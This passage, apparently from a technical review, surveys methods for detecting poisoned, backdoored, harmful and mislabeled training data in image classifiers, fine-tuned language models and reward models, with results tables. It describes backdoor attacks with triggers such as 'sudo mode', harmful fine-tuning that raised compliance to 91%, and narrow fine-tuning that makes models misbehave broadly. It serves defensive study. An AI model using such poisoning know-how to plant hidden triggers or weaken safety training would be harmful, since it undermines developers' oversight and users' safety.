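The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Four changed the labels, using two triggers at two poisoning rates. The other four were clean-label attacks, two of which also distorted the images before adding the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% for the second attack in the table, and retrained the model. The last four columns give the attack's success rate in percent.

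| Attack | Poisoned share | AUROC | Nothing removed | Strongest feature | Spectral signatures | ISPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, trigger A | 1.5% | 0.94 | 87.9 | 0.8 | 73.8 | 0.7 |
| Changed labels, trigger A | 5% | 0.92 | 96.4 | 1.4 | 95.4 | 0.7 |
| Changed labels, trigger B | 1.5% | 0.74 | 50.5 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| Changed labels, trigger B | 5% | 0.80 | 99.2 | 2.3 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
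| Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 0.93 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 0.93 | 58.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Clean-label | 5% | 0.91 | 26.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Clean-label | 10% | 0.96 | 50.6 | 3.4 | 24.7 | 26.1 |

The strongest-feature method was the only one that brought every attack below 4%. ISPL (inverse self-paced learning), which assumes that poisons do not help the model on clean images, did slightly better on the first six attacks but did not stop the last two. ISPL also preserved more accuracy on clean test images, which was 86% to 87% before removal, about 86% after removal with ISPL, and 83% to 85% after removal with the strongest-feature method.

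Part of this loss comes from removing so many clean images. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned, at least 85% of the images in the top tenth must be clean. The method is therefore much better at stopping an attack than at identifying exactly which images are poisoned.

The approximate search also loses some accuracy. When Khaddaj and colleagues used the datamodels to score each image against the true group of poisons, AUROC was at least 0.97 for seven of the eight attacks. For trigger B at 1.5%, AUROC was 0.98 with the true group and 0.74 with the search. The trigger was clearly a strong feature, but the search did not fully recover the group.

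The eighth attack, trigger A at 5%, had an AUROC of 0.61 even with the true group. A random half of the training data contained about 1,250 poisons, so many that adding another no longer changed the margin. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack worked almost every time. This is consistent with the argument for the assumption, which guarantees a large strength for some number of poisons, but not necessarily for the number in a typical half of the data. Training the models on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99, and the table uses these models for this attack.

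A defender would struggle to notice this problem, because computing the AUROC requires knowing which images are poisoned. Trying several subset sizes would help, but each size requires a new set of models. The method may also flag a natural feature that is stronger than the trigger. Because it removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring images, it would discard legitimate images from a dataset with no backdoor.

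The computation is a greater obstacle for most users. Each experiment required training 100,000 models. The network was small and trained in about 40 seconds, so this took roughly a day on 16 GPUs. For a model that takes a day to train on one GPU, 100,000 runs would take about 17 years on the same hardware.

### Filters based on internal features

Spectral signatures, introduced by Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, need one trained model, plus another run after the removal. A network that has learned a backdoor represents the trigger strongly in its later layers. Within the attacker's class, the poisons' features therefore shift together in one direction. The method finds the direction v along which the class's features vary most and scores each image by

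((features of the image − average features of the class) · v)²

It then removes the highest-scoring images in every class and retrains. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates poisoned images from clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' average features is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance in any direction within either group and ε is the poisoned share of the class. The averages meet this condition if they are about 11σ apart when ε is 5%, or about 24σ apart when ε is 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it suggests why rare poisons are harder to find.

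In their experiments, 250 poisons were enough to make a CIFAR-10 model misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger. Removing the flagged images and retraining brought that rate close to the rate for a model trained on clean data. The method needs no trusted clean images, but it needs an upper limit on the number of poisons, and it removes 1.5 times that many images from every class. With a limit of 250, it would remove 3,750 of the 50,000 images, and at most 6.7% of those would be poisons.

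Activation clustering makes a similar assumption and also needs no trusted data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains that the network classifies a real fish as a fish by its fish features, but classifies a dog with a trigger as a fish by its dog features and the trigger together. Their activations in the last hidden layer should therefore differ. The method compresses these activations and splits each class in two with k-means. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so a further test has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The overview also reports that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, may not separate well.

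Clean-label poisons can be difficult for both methods. In one test from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned class had 800 images, including 100 poisons whose features closely resembled those of clean images. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images and found no poisons for most pairs of classes, although flagging at random would have found about 17. Not all clean-label attacks are hard to detect, since spectral signatures stopped both attacks with distorted images in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests.

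### Filters based on loss and noise

If models learn backdoors unusually early, a defender could look for training examples with unusually low loss, whereas a search for label errors looks for high loss. Li, Koren and colleagues found that simply removing low-loss images did not work. The average loss on backdoored images falls quickly, but some of them keep a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss.

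Anti-Backdoor Learning widens the gap in loss between clean and backdoored images by changing the training objective. Whenever the loss on an image falls below 0.5, the next step pushes it up again. This keeps the loss on most clean images from falling far below 0.5, but the loss on many backdoored images falls too fast for the correction to hold it there. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and uses them to make the model unlearn the backdoor. It needs no images known to be clean, but it is not meant to find every poison. If 10% of the data are poisons, it can isolate at most a tenth of them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes later variants that refine the split between clean and suspicious images to reduce false positives.

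*RPP* (randomized probability perturbation; Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that triggers tend to keep working when an image changes slightly. The method adds random noise to three copies of an image, records the largest change in any class probability for each copy, and averages the three values. An image with a low average is suspicious. The threshold is set using 100 trusted clean images, so that about 5% of clean images should fall below it.

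RPP is designed for datasets with classes of very different sizes, because rare classes give unreliable estimates of what is normal. The table gives the percentage of poisons found, then the percentage of clean images flagged, for versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class is 2 or 100 times the size of the smallest.

| Detector | BadNets, ratio 2 | BadNets, ratio 100 | Sleeper Agent, ratio 2 | Sleeper Agent, ratio 100 |
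|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6 / 1.2 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 60.0 / 2.3 | 33.6 / 20.5 |
| Activation clustering | 56.1 / 16.1 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 32.1 / 20.2 | 10.3 / 0.3 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 23.6 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 4.9 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 2.6 |
| RPP | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 93.8 / 24.7 | 59.2 / 3.8 |

RPP found the most poisons in all four tests, but it sometimes flagged far more clean images than its threshold was supposed to allow. Lin and colleagues derive a limit of about 6% for this setting, but the measured rate reached 24.7%. The derivation assumes that the trusted images behave like the clean training images. One possible reason is that the model has trained on the inspected images, which could make its predictions more stable on them than on the trusted ones.

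### What a few trusted images add

A small trusted set can also show how images within a class normally vary. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 clean images per class for this. Its method subtracts from each training image's features the closest weighted average of the clean images' features. An unusual but legitimate image may also leave a large remainder, so the method looks for a shift that many images in a class share. It flags images only in classes where this shift is much larger than in the others, choosing those furthest along it.

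Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. SCR found 99.7% of the poisons on average and flagged 2.0% of the clean images. The next best detector was SPECTRE, a more robust version of spectral signatures, which found 86.0% even though Yang and colleagues gave it the attacked class and the number of poisons. FLARE, which combines features from all layers and also needs no clean images, found 41.3%. In models retrained without the images SCR flagged, the attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on average.

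For BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%, SCR flagged about 491 of the 500 poisons (98.2%) and about 505 of the 49,500 clean images (1.02%), so its precision was only about 49%. It flagged nothing on clean versions of all three datasets in the study, which is an important advantage over methods that always remove a fixed share of the data. SCR compares classes on the assumption that the attacker targets only one, so an attack on most classes at once might not stand out.

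SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, needs only 20 clean images for CIFAR-10, but it also needs two confirmed poisons. It compares each training image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate dataset, and removes the image if the poisons receive at least half of the total similarity weight. On four clean-label backdoors, SAGE reduced attack success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. FLARE reduced them to 10% or less, but it removed so much data that accuracy dropped to about 50%. A defender with two confirmed poisons already knows about the attack, so SAGE is more useful for finding the remaining poisons than for a first inspection.

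### Influence scores when the trigger is known

Influence scores might do better if the defender could test the model with the trigger. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) examined this on CIFAR-10 in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. They gave each class its own trigger, a small black-and-white pattern, added it to 50 of the class's training images, and labeled those images as the next class in the list. The attack worked almost every time. For each of 100 test images with a trigger, every method had to retrieve the 50 training images with the same trigger.

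The table gives the share of the 50 that appear in each method's top 50, and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct image.

| Method | Share found | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| TracIn, final checkpoint only | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Feature similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
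| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |

TracIn and TRAK found no more of the poisons than random selection did. The influence function often ranked one poison near the top but found only about 3 of the 50. Comparing features from the network's last hidden layer found almost all 50 without using gradients. The influence methods used only the final model, so the low-loss penalty probably affected them. The study did not include renormalized influence, which corrects for this penalty.

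Information loss, the method that Tailor and colleagues propose, measures how much more uncertain the model's output on a test image would be without a group of training images. If v is the variance of the output, the score is

½ ln(v without the group / v with the group)

Tailor and colleagues estimate these variances from gradients of the model's output rather than its loss. The estimates do not depend on the training labels, so fitting a label closely does not by itself shrink the score.

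The formula also accounts for mutual support. Suppose the variance is 1 before training on any of the 50 poisons, and each poison contributes as much information as a measurement with a variance of 1. Training on all 50 lowers the variance to 1/51. Removing one raises it to 1/50, for a score of about 0.01. Removing all 50 gives a score of 1.97, while the 50 individual scores add up to only about 0.5.

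The test covered only one kind of attack and assumed that the defender already had images with the trigger. Using ten triggers may also have made the test harder for the influence methods. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that, in language models, influence functions detected backdoored examples well with one trigger but much less accurately as the number of triggers grew, while feature similarity remained fairly accurate.

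## Backdoored and unsafe examples in language-model fine-tuning data

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of requests and answers. A few bad examples can do a lot of damage during fine-tuning. In one experiment from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 20 harmful answers raised the share of new harmful requests it complied with from 0.24% to 91%. Mixing in 230 harmless answers barely lowered that share.

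### Harmful tokens among ordinary ones

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss on an answer is the average of −log p over its tokens, so its gradient is the average of the tokens' gradients. Most tokens in a harmful answer are ordinary words, and their gradients can outweigh those of the few harmful tokens.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two harmful answers have 100 tokens each, and every token's gradient has length 1. Five tokens in each answer carry the harmful content, and their gradients point in the same direction across both answers. The gradients of the other 95 tokens point in unrelated directions. The cosine between the two answers' gradients is then only about 0.2. If each answer had 20 tokens, still with five harmful ones, the cosine would be about 0.6.

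Ordinary tokens can also make unrelated answers look alike. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one both contain 20 tokens of stock phrases such as "here are the steps", and the gradients of these tokens all point in the same direction. The cosine similarity between the two answers' gradients is then about 0.8. Backdoored examples are even harder to tell apart from clean ones, because they may differ only by a trigger word and a few words of the answer.

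A plain dot product of gradients also favors short answers, whatever they contain. Averaging unrelated token gradients shrinks the result by the square root of their number. If each token's gradient had length 1, a four-token answer would have a gradient of length 0.5 and a 100-token answer one of length 0.1.

### A negative result for influence functions

The 2024 study tested three influence scores on Llama 2 and on Mistral, another chat model of about the same size. One was the plain product of two gradients. The others were LiSSA, which Koh and Liang also used, and DataInf, a faster approximation of the influence function. For comparison, the study also ranked training examples by feature similarity, the cosine between the model's internal representations of two examples. It fine-tuned all models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

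In the first task, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples and a varying number of harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Each method ranked the training examples for each new harmful request. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of requests for which the top-ranked example was harmful, and the second is the percentage of the 20 harmful examples ranked in the top 20.

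| Method | Llama 2, 50% harmful | Llama 2, 8% harmful | Mistral, 50% harmful | Mistral, 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 95.0 / 65.4 | 0.1 / 13.4 | 82.5 / 52.1 | 21.2 / 10.7 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 / 65.5 | 0.3 / 14.3 | 82.5 / 52.0 | 21.2 / 10.8 |
| DataInf | 92.5 / 58.8 | 7.3 / 13.6 | 92.5 / 42.5 | 10.0 / 10.1 |
| Feature similarity | 97.5 / 97.9 | 97.7 / 51.3 | 100 / 98.4 | 96.0 / 16.1 |

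When 8% of the data is harmful, a random ranking would score about 8 on both measures. Two of the influence scores did far worse than random at choosing the top example for Llama 2, perhaps because a few harmless examples with large gradients ranked first for almost every request. For example, given a request about insider trading, the gradient product and LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first, while feature similarity chose instructions for identity theft.

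Feature similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but it was much worse at finding all of them. On Mistral, when harmful data was rare, its top 20 contained only about three of the 20 harmful examples. That is enough to show a developer what kind of data caused a problem, but not enough to clean the dataset.

The second task was to match test examples with training examples of the same class. For arithmetic problems sorted by type of calculation, the top match was correct at least 94% of the time with every influence score. For sentences labeled with one of five emotions, it was correct only 27% to 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and about 90% for feature similarity. The third task was the backdoor test mentioned earlier, with triggers such as "sudo mode". The influence scores found about three quarters of the matching poisoned examples when there was one trigger,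 but only about a quarter or less when there were five, while feature similarity still found around 90%.

These tests count a training example as influential if it belongs to the right category, which suits a method that looks for similar content. The study therefore also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. Feature similarity's selections gave better models on emotions and on a grammar task, but there was little difference on arithmetic. This is some evidence that the selected examples also mattered for training, although examples from the right classes would probably be useful however they were chosen.

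### Why the scores might fail

One of the study's three proposed explanations is that the curvature correction may hardly change the ranking. The correction multiplies by the inverse of H + λI, where H is the Hessian and λ is a small constant added to its diagonal. If the loss curves in only a few of the many directions, this inverse is close to 1/λ in nearly all of them, and multiplying by a constant does not change a ranking. This fits the table, where LiSSA and the plain gradient product give almost identical results.

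However, the argument depends on where the gradients point. With λ = 0.1, the inverse multiplies a gradient's component along a flat direction by 10 and its component along a direction with curvature 10 by about 0.1. The few curved directions could still matter if the examples' gradients lie mostly along them.

Another explanation is that the influence function assumes the model has converged, but fine-tuning often stops before it clearly has. When the ranking was repeated at different points in fine-tuning, the accuracy of the influence scores was low and unstable, while feature similarity did well throughout.

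The third explanation is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. This is limited evidence for the explanation, because an influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size, and two movements of equal length can have opposite effects on the same answer.

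### Removing the ordinary tokens

If ordinary tokens hide the harmful ones, a natural response is to give the ordinary tokens less weight. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes attribution as an alternative to moderation classifiers, which are models trained to recognize unsafe text. These classifiers are expensive to train and cover only the categories of harm their developers chose in advance. Attribution instead compares the training data with a small set of unsafe examples, which a developer can change when a new problem appears.

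A revised version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses dilution. It distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from neutral ones, such as common function words and harmless facts. Its method, denoised representation attribution, reduces how much the neutral tokens contribute to the representations of both the training examples and the unsafe examples, then compares the two. The representations can be hidden states (the model's internal features) or gradients.

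In the earlier calculation, removing 80 of the 95 ordinary tokens from each harmful answer would raise the cosine from about 0.2 to about 0.6. The revised work reports that denoising improved attribution enough to outperform the best existing detectors, most of them moderation classifiers, at finding jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and at detecting gender bias.

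### Tracing through representations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from the same team that reported the negative result, introduces another way to avoid averaging over tokens. The method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), builds on the success of feature similarity and describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the model.

RepT describes each example with two lists of numbers. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the request, which summarizes the request just before the model starts to answer. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the answer, rather than with respect to the model's parameters. It indicates how the hidden state would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT joins the two lists and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the same description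 of the failed test example. It chooses the layer at the point where the hidden states of neighboring layers differ most, or the last layer if no such point stands out.

The backdoor test used 5,000 Alpaca examples, 5% of which were altered by adding the token "TY" to the start of the request and changing the sentiment of the answer. A separate test used 250 harmful examples and 4,750 ordinary ones, so both datasets contained 250 bad examples. The table gives the share of bad examples in the top 10 and the top 250 for Llama 2. LESS is a version of TracIn for language models that compresses the gradients and compares them by cosine similarity.

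| Method | Harmful, top 10 | Harmful, top 250 | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| TracIn | 0.035 | 0.132 | 0.038 | 0.062 |
| TracIn, normalized by layer | 0.635 | 0.188 | 0.124 | 0.068 |
| LESS | 0.904 | 0.240 | 0.121 | 0.072 |
| RepT | 0.996 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

On the backdoor, the gradient methods scored barely above the 0.05 expected from choosing at random, while RepT found almost all of the poisoned examples. RepT did about as well on two newer models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Normalization helped the gradient methods find harmful examples, as it did for poisoned images in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, but mainly at the top of the ranking. Nine of LESS's top ten examples were harmful, but its top 250 contained only about 60 of the 250 harmful examples.

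The backdoor test suits RepT well because the poisoned requests and the test request all start with the same token, so the hidden state can reveal the trigger directly. The comparison also omits plain feature similarity, which found 99.9% of the poisons in the team's earlier single-trigger test on Llama 2. For harmful examples, the team did test the two parts of RepT's description separately, and the combination worked better than either alone.

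Gradient methods were more useful when the fault was a wrong fact. The researchers added 100 false examples to 900 ordinary ones, such as examples giving the chemical symbol for silver as "Na" instead of "Ag". On Qwen2.5, false examples made up 97.5% of the influence function's top ten but only 43.4% of its top 100, compared with 96.9% of RepT's top 100. The gradient methods may have done better here because the false examples repeat the same wrong token, often in short answers, so its gradient is less diluted. The false examples were also easier to find by chance, since they made up 10% of the data.

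Because RepT keeps a gradient for each position in the answer, it can also indicate which words matter. The score of token j in a training answer is

score(j) = (Σᵢ ĝᵢ) · ĝⱼ

where ĝⱼ is the gradient at that token, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the scaled gradients of all tokens in the test answer. When a model wrongly gave "Na" as the element with atomic number 47, the scores picked out "Na" in a training answer about Roman coins. A developer could use this to correct a single word instead of deleting the whole example.

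RepT is also fast when fine-tuning changes all the parameters. On a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140, while the influence function ran out of memory. With LoRA, the difference in time largely disappears because LESS has far fewer parameters to process. On the 70-billion-parameter version, LESS took 4.76 hours and RepT took 4.97, but 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

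### Biased answers to ordinary questions

Harmful requests and trigger words are fairly conspicuous. A subtler attack adds answers that are reasonable apart from a slant. Panda and colleagues tested this kind of attack with f-INE, their method based on how the distribution of gradient products differs with and without an example. They added 50 biased instructions about either Joe Biden or abortion to LIMA, a set of high-quality instructions, and fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One biased answer lists two diplomatic initiatives by Biden, then adds that critics consider them more about appearances than effective change.

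On ten multiple-choice questions about each subject, the attack increased negative answers by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with a model trained on the clean data. With these questions as test examples, f-INE placed more than 60% of the biased Biden instructions in the top 20% of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. A reviewer who checked the top 20% of f-INE's ranking would still miss up to 40% of the biased instructions.

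One training example that LESS missed was a short story in which Biden remembers his childhood in Scranton. Only a few phrases are unfavorable to him, including a closing doubt about whether the memories reflect the unity he preaches. LESS averages gradient similarity over checkpoints, and the story's average was close to zero. f-INE compares the distributions of similarities with and without the story. Their averages were nearly the same, but one had a long tail of high values, so the story received a score of 2.64 and ranked in the top 10%.

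The scores also varied less between training runs. Across three runs, the average variation in an example's score, relative to the score's size, was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. However, f-INE needs many saved checkpoints. Panda and colleagues used 100 and found that it worked less well with fewer.

### Attribution against safety classifiers

To find unsafe content, a developer could run a moderation classifier on the training data instead of using attribution. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *DATE-LM*. In each test, they hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest or JailbreakBench among 10,000 ordinary conversations. They also gave the attribution methods 10 to 30 other unsafe examples from the same source to compare with the training data.

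A second version of the test added 66 to 121 safe refusals, in which a user asks for something harmful and the model declines. Developers often include such examples in fine-tuning data to make a model safer, so a filter should keep them. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (very similar to average precision), averaged over the three sources. A random ranking would score below 0.01.

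| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Feature similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Feature similarity, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC), Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
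| Gradient product, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.550 | 0.302 |

When the data contained no refusals, feature similarity on the larger model beat every classifier. Adding refusals reduced its score by 0.40 but hardly changed WildGuard's. The attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most suspicious examples. Influence should in principle distinguish refusals from harmful answers, because training on a refusal makes a harmful answer less likely, which should give the refusal a negative score. But their shared subject and style seem to have outweighed this difference.

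The averages hide some large differences between sources. On JailbreakBench without refusals, all the gradient methods scored at least 0.999 on the two smallest models, slightly above WildGuard's 0.989. Jiao and colleagues suggest that this data was easy to match because its structure is highly regular. With refusals added, none of the gradient methods scored above 0.60, while WildGuard scored 0.972. ToxicChat was the hardest source for the classifiers. Even with refusals, feature similarity on the larger model scored slightly higher there than WildGuard, 0.60 to 0.55.

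A classifier is therefore the better first choice for familiar kinds of unsafe content, especially when the data contains refusals. Attribution is more promising when classifiers perform poorly on a type of content and a developer already has a few good examples of it. Moderation classifiers would also help little in finding the biased LIMA instructions or a backdoor that only changes the sentiment of an answer, since neither contains plainly unsafe text.

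In the main experiments, the attribution methods used the test answers supplied with the unsafe datasets. When Jiao and colleagues replaced these with unsafe answers written by the fine-tuned model, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, no better than chance. One likely reason is that gradients on text sampled from a model average to zero over many samples, because the text follows the model's own predictions. Selecting only unsafe answers leaves some signal, but much of each gradient is noise. This is a serious problem for tracing a failure back to training examples, because the model's own answer is often the only evidence of the failure.

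The simpler methods also need less compute. In a separate part of the benchmark, the researchers selected 10,000 useful fine-tuning examples from a pool of 200,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing gradients took about nine hours on one GPU and comparing features took about four, while training on the selected examples took an hour and a half. A classifier of similar size should need about as much compute as comparing features, since both require only one pass through a model and no gradients. EK-FAC and DataInf were too demanding to run on this model.

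More accurate detection did not always produce a safer model. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked most unsafe and retrained the model. They report that removing LESS's choices improved safety more than removing those of strong baselines, even though the best classifiers generally ranked unsafe examples more accurately than LESS did.

### Checking each gradient before training

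All the attribution methods above need a failure or some unsafe examples to start from. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead screens for backdoored examples before fine-tuning begins, using only each example's own gradient. It uses the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible token. This gradient is a matrix, and the method keeps only an eighth of its rows and columns to save time.

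Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns and gives the strength of each as a singular value. GradSentry divides the 16 largest singular values by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

entropy = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The result is close to 0 if one pattern dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four patterns instead of 16, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would give an entropy of 0.12, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give 0.92.

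Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoored example spreads its gradient over more patterns than a clean one, because it must link the trigger to the attacker's answer as well as reinforce patterns the model already knows. GradSentry therefore flags examples whose gradients have high entropy. It sets the threshold in the valley between two peaks in the distribution of entropies, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

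GradSentry was tested on Llama 2 with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including rare tokens, a fixed sentence and a biblical writing style. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attacks never succeeded on models trained without the flagged examples. Precision was at least 95% on three datasets but only 53% to 58% on WebQA, so almost half of the examples flagged there were clean.

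GraCeFul, an earlier method that groups examples by their gradients, was slightly more precise than GradSentry on most datasets but missed about 11% of the WebQA poisons. It also performed poorly when more than half of the data was poisoned, because the poisons were then the larger group. GradSentry found every poison when anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data was poisoned. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and was faster than GraCeFul in every test.

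The results may depend heavily on answer length. The gradient for the output layer is a sum of one simple pattern per token, so short answers produce few patterns. If the loss covers only the answer, an answer of six tokens or fewer can't reach the fallback threshold of 0.7. Question-answering datasets like these have mostly short answers, and every attack in the tests added the same phrase, an invitation to click a malicious link. This made the poisoned answers longer than the clean ones, and the extra length alone could explain much of the difference in entropy. A harder test would use long clean answers, or a backdoor that changes an answer without making it longer.

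### Harmful content and harmful effects

Most of these tests score a method on whether it finds examples with bad content, but such examples may contribute very unequally to a model's behavior. Training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Concept Influence*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on four such datasets, then removed the most influential examples to make the model less "evil", or the least influential to make it more so, as judged by another language model. How well this worked depended on the attribution method, which would not happen if all the examples contributed equally. Li, Li and colleagues report in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* that fine-tuning sets often contain examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety. Conversely, removing the examples that visibly show a trait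 may not remove the trait. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this on the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open language model, for habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Even with many attribution methods, filtering and retraining often had very little effect.

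## Wrong and biased preference labels in reward models

After fine-tuning a language model on example answers, developers often train it further on comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. If annotators tend to mark longer or more flattering answers as better, the reward model learns to give such answers higher scores.

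### The loss on a pair of answers

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Let Δ be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one. The probability of the recorded label is σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the loss is

loss = −log σ(Δ)

If d is the gradient of the preferred answer's reward minus the gradient of the rejected answer's reward, the gradient of the loss is

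∇loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) d

A training step therefore widens the gap between the two rewards, and the size of the step scales with the weight 1 − σ(Δ). The weight is 0.88 for a pair with a gap of −2, which the model ranks opposite to its label, but only 0.05 for a pair with a gap of +3.

Putting this gradient into the influence function gives the influence of a training pair on a validation pair, whose gap and gradient difference are Δ′ and d′:

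influence = (1 − σ(Δ)) (1 − σ(Δ′)) dᵀH⁻¹d′

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a Hessian-free version for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

Flipping the label of the training pair reverses the signs of both Δ and d, so the factor 1 − σ(Δ) in the influence score becomes −σ(Δ).

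| Gap before the flip | Factor with the original label | Factor with the flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| +3 | 0.05 | −0.95 |

If the rest of the formula equals 2, the second pair has an influence of about +0.1 with its original label and −1.9 with the flipped one. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore does about twenty times as much harm as the right label does good. This stops being true once the model memorizes the wrong label, because the factor then shrinks again.

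### Why test accuracy hides swapped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether bad labels lower a reward model's accuracy on test pairs. The experiment used HH, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs of chatbot answers. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs and trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion.

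Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap on those pairs shrank much faster. According to a fitted curve, DeBERTa's gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this difference. If annotators prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 2.2 between their scores. Swapping a random 16% of the labels reduces A's share of wins to 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77% and the best-fitting gap to 1.2. The gap nearly halves, but A still scores higher than B, and accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

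Smaller gaps matter when a developer uses the rewards. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests. For each request, Wu picked the answer that each corrupted reward model scored highest, then scored it with the clean reward model. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as corruption increased, and it vanished at 50% corruption. The corrupted models' scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

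The damage also depends on which labels are swapped. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People probably mislabel pairs with small gaps most often, so random swaps may understate the damage from real mistakes.

Asking annotators to justify their choices may not catch the errors. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of answers, and on some trials the next page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected.

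### Planted preferences for length and flattery

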